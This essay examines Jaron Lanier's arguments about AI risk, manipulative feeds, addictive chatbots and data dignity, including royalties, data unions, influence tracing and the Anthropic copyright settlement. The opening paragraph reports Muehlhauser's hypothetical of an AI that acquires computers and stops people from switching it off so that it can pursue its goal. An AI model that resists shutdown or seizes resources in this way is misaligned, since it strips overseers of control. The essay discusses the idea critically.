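In his reply, Muehlhauser explained why a machine might do harm without hating anybody. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would help, so it would have a reason to acquire them. People might switch it off or build a rival, so it would have a reason to stop them. He argued that the same holds for almost any goal, because resources and self-protection would help achieve it.

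Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied to Lanier and the other Edge contributors in "Of Myths and Moonshine". He was worried about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective, not about machines becoming conscious or evil. If an outcome depends on many variables and the objective people give the machine mentions only some of them, the machine will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a program told only to deliver parcels as fast as possible may waste fuel, wear out tyres and endanger pedestrians, because its objective doesn't mention them. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

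Russell also pointed out that a capable machine on the internet would already have access to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. This is awkward for Lanier's policy because a government can't ban email, bank transfers or power grids the way it can ban a drone that has no other use.

Even when the drones already exist, it matters who or what controls them, for at least three reasons. A controller that adapts may learn where the nets are and get around a defence that worked the day before, which a random process can't do. A controller that can plan may respond to a ban on one device by finding another, or by paying people to build it. And a program doesn't need recruits, while teenagers and terrorists have to find accomplices, who get frightened, quarrel, talk to the police or lose interest. Much of what protects people from small violent groups depends on this need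 for accomplices, and none of it works on software that can be copied.

The speed of machines can also matter. Muehlhauser mentioned the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated algorithms nearly bankrupted it in 2012, faster than any human could react. The original mistake was made by a technician who had not copied new code to one of the firm's servers. Lanier could fairly cite this as support for his view, but the same mistake by someone placing orders by telephone would have cost far less.

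Lanier was right in 2014 that no algorithm could run the second scenario, and Muehlhauser did not think human-level AI was close either. He cited a survey of leading AI scientists whose median answers gave a 10% chance of it by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050, and said his own estimates were later. He wanted work to begin early because he expected the problem to take decades. What is true only "for the time being" is a poor basis for a policy that has to last, and Russell gave a warning from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

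### How a feed changes its users

In 2014 Lanier worried about a less dramatic danger. He predicted "mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet", the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. His mildest example was Netflix, whose recommendations he thought distracted viewers from how few films it had to stream at the time. He did not blame the company, since in his view every theatre needs a barker on the street.

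Other recommendation systems bothered Lanier more. They learn from what people choose, but people choose from what the system has already shown them. To find out what people want, he argued, the system would have to observe some who had never seen its suggestions. Otherwise it measures only which manipulations work. He thought nobody could tell where measurement ended and manipulation began at Amazon, Facebook or a dating app. That claim is slightly too strong, because a company can withhold recommendations from a random group of users and compare the results. But even those users have spent years with other recommendation systems, so the comparison can't show what they would have liked without any.

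In 2018 Lanier developed this into a book about behaviour modification, in which systems steadily shape what users do by measuring their responses and adjusting what they see. In the extract The Idler published as *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now*, he discusses admissions by two former Facebook executives, Sean Parker and Chamath Palihapitiya. Parker had said the company got people addicted on purpose.

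The book describes a loop in which a program shows an advertisement a few seconds after a video the user enjoys, then tries a slightly different delay. If the user becomes more likely to buy, the program keeps the new timing and tries it on thousands of similar people. Nobody at the company needs to know why it works. Likes and replies arrive unpredictably, which keeps people checking, much as a slot machine keeps gamblers playing. ArtsJournal's *Social Media May Be Squashing Human Spirituality, Not To Mention Hope* quotes Lanier describing the whole design as "based on sneakiness and manipulation".

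People who notice this still find it hard to leave. In *Delete Your Account*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Lanier explained that everyone is on Facebook because everyone else is, so they would all have to leave at once, which would take a "supernatural degree of coordination". Addiction makes leaving even harder.

This is a good account of how a company can harm people without intending each harm, but it fits badly with the drone argument. A newspaper advertisement also acts on its readers, but Lanier thinks a feed is worse because a program watches each person and adapts, so here the controller matters a great deal. America Magazine's reviewer noted that in the same book he called AI "nothing but a story we tell about our code", and considered this an exaggeration. Lanier can consistently say that a feed is not a creature, but he can't also say that its algorithm matters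 little.

Jaron Lanier draws a practical conclusion about responsibility. A paper on his website argues that Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, should protect human speech and not "algorithmic virality". A company would then be responsible for what its programs promote.

### Extinction by misunderstanding

Lanier considers human extinction possible. "Extinction is on the table", he told *The Guardian* in November 2022. When the newspaper asked him in March 2023 whether AI could outsmart people and take over, he replied that the question "makes no sense" because its terms were fictions, according to the opening of the interview reproduced by REDEF. He feared that people would use technology to become unintelligible to one another, until they no longer understood enough to act in their own interest and "we die through insanity, essentially",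 as quoted in Landymore's *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*.

Fakery is part of the same worry. People survive by passing each other information, and if they can't tell a real video from a false one, they may fail to agree that a war or an epidemic has started. These early steps are easy to believe, but extinction is harder to accept as the last one, because people have lived through long periods of propaganda and mass delusion without dying out, and Lanier did not say what would make this time fatal. He had rejected the takeover scenario as speculative, but his own is speculative too.

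The two dangers can also occur together. People who can't agree on what is true will find it harder to control a powerful machine, and a machine that is good at persuasion could make the confusion worse.

In 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed open letters about AI risk. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and another compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Lanier's list of his own writings and interviews includes neither letter, though it would not necessarily include letters he had only signed.

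### AI lovers and addictive chatbots

A chatbot can do what a feed does, but in a more intimate setting. In his 2025 essay "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", Lanier asked what an artificial lover would do to the person, and put aside the question of whether the lover is real. He advised readers to be pessimistic, because people in love are easy to fool.

He returned to the subject in autumn 2026. According to *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, he warned that AI companies were repeating the mistakes of social media, used the phrase "addicted to addiction", and questioned the habit of treating chatbots as a new species. He suggested that the industry try to build non-addictive chatbots. This is more useful than telling people to delete their accounts, since many need a chatbot for work.

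According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, research presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction found that some people's chatbot use had become addictive and was affecting their daily lives. The researchers pointed to the chatbot's genie-like ability to grant almost any wish at once, and thought that design might be partly to blame. Lanier's book describes a loop in which rewards are unpredictable, but a chatbot may be hard to give up because it hardly ever disappoints.

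SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports on an August paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford. Zhang called AI companionship a social snack, if not "downright junk food". Confiding in someone usually brings two people closer, but among users of AI companions, those who confided most had the lowest well-being. The pattern was strongest among people with few human contacts.

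That association is compatible with Lanier's warning, but it does not by itself show that companion chatbots make people unhappy. People may confide more because they are already unhappy, and those with few friends have more reason to look for company. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some people to use a companion and others not to, then follow both groups long enough to see a change.

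StarTalk's *Fixing the Internet with Jaron Lanier* discusses whether lawsuits are the way to beat social media addiction. A lawsuit against a chatbot's maker would focus on the company rather than the machine, as Lanier wants, because the chatbot itself cannot be sued and a court would examine what the company knew and did.

### Harm that nobody chose

Lanier's example of the feed resembles the problem Russell described. A company sets a program to sell more or to hold people's attention. That objective does not include how users feel afterwards, so the program is not set up to protect them.

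Lanier can reply that people chose the objective, profit from it, and can change it when they see the damage. Parker's admission supports him, since it suggests that the addiction was deliberate. Saying "the AI did it" lets the company escape some of the blame. Lanier's advice about actuators can also help, because a program with no connection to a bank or a power grid can't directly damage either.

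This reply works best where a company gains from the harm, because a fine or a lawsuit can then give it a reason to stop, and less well where the harm surprises the company too. Knight Capital already had reason to be careful because its own money was at risk, yet its algorithms still nearly ruined it.

Contrary to the drone argument, two programs with the same connections but different objectives can also do very different amounts of harm. This is autonomy risk, and a person can accept that it exists without believing that either program is conscious or alive.

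Lanier could rightly say that engineers can study a faulty program without calling it a creature, as they do with an autopilot. Courts and governments can also hold a company responsible for what its programs do. But the company's engineers would not learn from a fine why a program had gone wrong, or how to notice the next time it happens.

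## Data dignity and who should be paid

If a language model is a collaboration, as Lanier holds, the collaborators have a claim to some of the money it earns. He developed this argument years before chatbots made it urgent, while trying to explain why the internet was making a few companies so rich.

### Kodak, Instagram and unpaid users

In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, Lanier wrote about "siren servers", powerful computer networks that gather people's data without paying for it and concentrate the profit. Some profit by modifying people's behaviour, but his main complaint in the book was about livelihoods. Salon's *Jaron Lanier* reprints his best-known example, which compares Kodak, with more than 140,000 employees at its height, to Instagram, which had 13 when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. Lanier asked what had become of the jobs and the wealth. Kaul (2013),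 in *How internet makes only a 'few' wealthy and destroys jobs*, quotes his answer that Instagram owed its value to the millions of people who contributed to it without pay.

Lanier told Salon that photography probably needed as many contributors as before, but that their rewards had changed. Kodak's workers received salaries and pensions, whereas Instagram's users received reputation and favours, which are pleasant but don't support anyone through an illness or old age.

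TechnoLlama's *How many people were employed in the taking of this picture?* makes the main criticism of this comparison, which is that a whole industry replaced Kodak, not Instagram. SanDisk and Kingston, which make memory cards, each employed more than 4,000 people, and Fujifilm employed about 35,000. Other companies made the phones, printers and storage that digital photography needs. The blogger had not read the book, but the objection is sound. Lanier also switched from workers to users partway through the comparison, and Kodak never paid its customers for their photos either. Unlike Kodak's business, Instagram's depends on the photos themselves, which supports a claim to payment but does not show that the internet destroyed 140,000 jobs.

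Lanier proposed that networks pay people a small sum whenever their contributions prove useful, and that people pay for what they use. Brito (2013), in *Jaron Lanier's Strange Fantasy*, replied that people who post cat videos for nothing must already be getting something out of it, and that users accept tracking in exchange for free services. Lanier's answer, in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, was that a fair trade needs parties with roughly equal bargaining power, and users have to accept whatever the company offers. Both men can be right, since people may be better off with Facebook than without it and still get a poor share of what it earns.

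### The translators behind the machine

In his 2014 talk on the myth of AI, Lanier used machine translation, a better example than Kodak. For about three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere found that a program could instead match phrases in a new document with phrases in a huge collection of human translations. Lanier thought the results were fantastic. But news and slang change every day, so the companies had to keep collecting new examples from millions of translators, without telling or paying them.

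Lanier called translators "the opposite of a buggy whip" because machine translation was cutting their pay while still depending on their work. People often compare workers who lose out to technology with the makers of buggy whips, whom nobody needed once cars replaced horses.

Translators did lose work, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, who compared parts of the United States with different rates of Google Translate use. Each extra percentage point of use was associated with translator employment growing about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. They estimated that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the estimate provides little evidence about the effect of chatbots.

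The second half of Lanier's claim, that the machine needs new translations every day, has weakened. A language model learns a great deal from text in each language separately, so it can pick up new slang from ordinary posts. People still have to write those posts, but they don't have to be translators. Many more people therefore have a claim to payment, and the translators' share of it is smaller.

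### Unions for data

A translator who asked Google for money alone would probably get none, because Google can do without any one translator. In "A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society" (2018), Lanier and Weyl therefore proposed organisations that would bargain for many people at once. They called them mediators of individual data, or MIDs. The Good Men Project republished an account of the plan, and Digitopoly's *Paying for Data* (2019) examines its economics. It would work roughly like this:

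1. People gain a legal right to withhold their data, and technology that makes the right easy to use.
2. They join a MID, which resembles a union.
3. The MID negotiates royalties or wages with companies and handles the payments.
4. People pay for services, such as Facebook, that use data from others.

According to Xische's *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity*, Lanier would let people choose a free service over payment, provided they could see what data the company collected and how it was used. Lanier and Weyl cited estimates that many Americans could earn $500 to $1,000 a year from their data, but they thought these were too low and suggested that a family of four could make up to $20,000. Lanier and Balwit's *Data Dignity* (2020) summed up the idea as paying people more often for the value they create online.

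That year Weyl and Lanier (2020), in *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, also used the idea to question the AI race with China. The usual argument was that AI needs ever more data, that China can collect it without worrying about privacy, and that whichever power first achieves superhuman AI will probably dominate. On this view, the West could not protect privacy and still compete.

Weyl and Lanier replied that China's greatest advantage, ahead of its surveillance, was a vast hidden workforce labelling data. They thought these workers would be more productive if they could understand and improve the systems they labelled data for, as Toyota's factory workers had done in the 1970s and 1980s. They described AI as an ideology in which a small technical elite builds systems to replace most other people, and they thought a democracy that raced to build it had already conceded defeat. As an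 alternative, they pointed to Taiwan, where almost half the population had joined a platform for sharing data and deliberating on public questions.

Taiwan is a good example of citizens taking part in technology, but it does not show that such a country would keep up with a rival that has more capable AI, which is what people worried about China wanted to know.

The essay also addressed the objection that AI was beginning to train itself. Weyl and Lanier answered that it could do so only for a narrow class of problems, such as board games and some mathematics, and called such cases "rare and not representative of real-world problems". The class has turned out to be more valuable than they expected. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by rewarding correct final answers, without giving it human examples of reasoning. This training raised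 its score on a mathematics competition for American school students from 15.6% to 71%. Companies can use a similar method to train models to program, since tests show whether the code works.

But DeepSeek started with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. Machine-made text is a risky substitute. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare material and eventually produce nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original human data in the training data avoids this collapse. Companies therefore still depend on human writing, but much of what they need is old, and its authors can't withdraw it by going on strike.

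### Can anyone trace the influence?

By 2023 Lanier wanted to trace a model's output back to the people who had influenced it most, which UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) calls a "provenance calculation". NAB Amplify reported that he accepted such a system might not account for the billions of people who had made only "ambient contributions". It would start with the most distinctive and influential contributors, and unions and guilds might bring in others over time.

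Lanier had explained the basic calculation to Knowledge at Wharton ten years earlier. A company would estimate how much less its service would be worth without one person's contribution. He thought a company that could not estimate this should not make money from the service. He expected the values of the individual contributions to add up to the value of the whole collection.

Lanier's test values each contributor by what the service would lose without them, and these values usually would not add up to the value of the whole service. Suppose a service needs one good translation of a phrase and two translators have supplied it. If either translation disappears, the service loses nothing, so each is worth zero by Lanier's test. If both disappear, the service fails. Economists can avoid this problem with the Shapley value, which is the difference a contributor makes on joining, averaged over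 every possible order in which the contributors could join. It gives each translator half the value. Ten contributors can already join in more than three million orders, so anyone valuing the contributors to a language model has to approximate.

Researchers have made progress with approximations. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how a model's answers would change if a training passage had slightly more weight. They applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Tyler Chang and colleagues searched more than 160 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of training text for the passages that influenced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the most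 influential passages were often not the ones that stated the relevant fact, and that an older keyword-based search was better at finding those that did.

This makes it hard to decide whom to pay. If a chatbot correctly explains how a rare disease spreads, the money could go to the doctor who published the explanation or to whoever wrote the text that made the model more likely to give it. OLMoTrace, a simpler tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes seconds to find training text that matches an answer word for word. But a match does not prove that the text influenced the answer, and outsiders can use such a tool only when a company opens its training data. Lanier's 2023 plan to begin with a few distinctive contributors is more practical than the "universal royalty scheme" he described in 2013.

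### What the payments would add up to

Suppose AI companies take in $100 billion a year and give a tenth of it to contributors. A billion people sharing that equally would get $10 each, while limiting it to a million people would give them $10,000 each and leave nearly everyone with nothing. Brito similarly calculated that Instagram's entire sale price would have given each user a single payment of $28. By contrast, paying $20,000 a year for every four Americans would cost about $1.7 trillion annually.

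Digitopoly, citing work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, explains that one person's data sells for so little because a company building a prediction program can usually replace it with someone else's. Collective bargaining could raise the price, but the blogger had taken part in disputes over music royalties and found it hard to agree even on how to structure the prices. He also points out that when a merchant pays for data, it may pass the cost on to customers.

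Lanier expected personal data to become more valuable every year, and wondered in 2013 whether a typical person's data might one day be worth more than a poverty-level income. He has since focused more on new kinds of work. Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier on The AI future where humans get paid* describes his hope for a "creativity economy", in which people earn money by contributing to AI through kinds of creative work that don't exist yet. He prefers this to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which he considers unstable.

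Lanier's goals of spreading income widely and rewarding better work conflict. In 2013 he wanted a digital economy with a large middle class, in which incomes formed a bell curve instead of going to a few winners. Paying people according to their influence on a model could easily concentrate income among a few people, much as royalties do in music. A flat payment would spread the money more evenly, but it would not reward better work.

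### Who would control the data

The critics in The Good Men Project's article worried more about corporate power than about how payments would be calculated. Christopher Jon Sprigman, a law professor at New York University, expected users to receive "crumbs" while companies benefited from having data described as property. If people own their data, a company can press them to sell it outright or offer them a discount for exclusive use. Lanier and Weyl answered that mediators of individual data (MIDs) must not allow permanent sales. The article asks how long such a rule would survive lobbying by technology companies.

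The MIDs might become gatekeepers too. Their members would have to trust them to check the accounts of companies whose systems they can't see into. The sociologist Nick Couldry compared this to being blindfolded in a market. The article added that a factory worker in Mumbai might have to sell quickly because she needs the money, while a professor in Boston could hold out for better terms.

Ulises Mejias, who studies media, objected to the whole approach, arguing that if a company had hidden cameras in someone's home, offering to pay for the recordings would not restore that person's dignity. Weyl and Lanier thought payment was the only alternative to a culture of surveillance, because people who earn money gain a stronger voice and can choose to work less. This answer suits writers better than people under surveillance, since a novelist can choose to write fewer books but a person being tracked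 cannot stop having a location.

### What authors have won so far

Authors have won a large sum from an AI company, though for a narrower reason than Lanier's. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. He wrote that the company could have bought books but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog".

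Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. AP (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first instalment, $2,203.56 a book, reached authors in late November. Publishers normally take half, which leaves many authors with about $1,100 a book so far.

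| | Anthropic settlement | Lanier's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives money | Copyright owners of the listed books | Anyone whose data contributes |
| Why | The company downloaded pirated copies | The company profits from the contribution |
| How much | About $3,000 a book, whatever its influence | Depends on influence or bargaining |
| For how long | One award, in instalments | As long as the contribution is useful |

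American courts have not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, published by The Rio Times in November 2026, describes conflicting rulings. In June 2025 two California judges, including Alsup, found that AI companies had made fair use of books, which the law allows without permission, but the other judge said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used the legal publisher Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so chatbot makers may still win.

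Some publishers have sold licences instead. In 2024 HarperCollins offered certain authors $2,500 a book for three years of AI training. Cohen, an author covered by the Anthropic settlement, wrote that he would be "unable to retire" on such payments and doubted that money alone could fully compensate authors.

One commentator told Fortune (2025) that large AI companies could afford $3,000 per work but smaller ones might struggle. Bloomberg Government's *An Anthropic Deal Won't Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* is more optimistic, and cites the growth of legal music streaming after courts shut down Napster. The effect on smaller companies depends largely on the form of payment. A flat fee per book favours rich companies. A share of revenue, which is closer to what Lanier wants, would cost a new company little until it had customers.

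Amodei once considered something like Lanier's scheme. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026) quotes a 2021 memo in which he imagined giving data producers a share of a model's profits in proportion to their contributions. He feared that "collective action problems" might prevent this. RadicalxChange, which Weyl founded, explains that a company that pays for data is at a disadvantage if its competitors use the same material for free. Early in 2021, according to the court's order, another Anthropic founder downloaded an online library of pirated books. A law that made every company pay for data would remove the disadvantage, at least within one country.

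Copyright law will not secure the payments Lanier wants. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys a book and trains on it owes the author nothing more. A translator whose employer owns the translation would have no claim, though Lanier would want the AI company to pay that translator. He also wants contributors to receive credit, which he compared in his lecture at Brown University to citations in a scientific paper. Credit, like payment, depends on tracing contributions, but it could reach people whose share of the money would be too small to send, and a mistaken credit is easier to correct than a mistaken payment.
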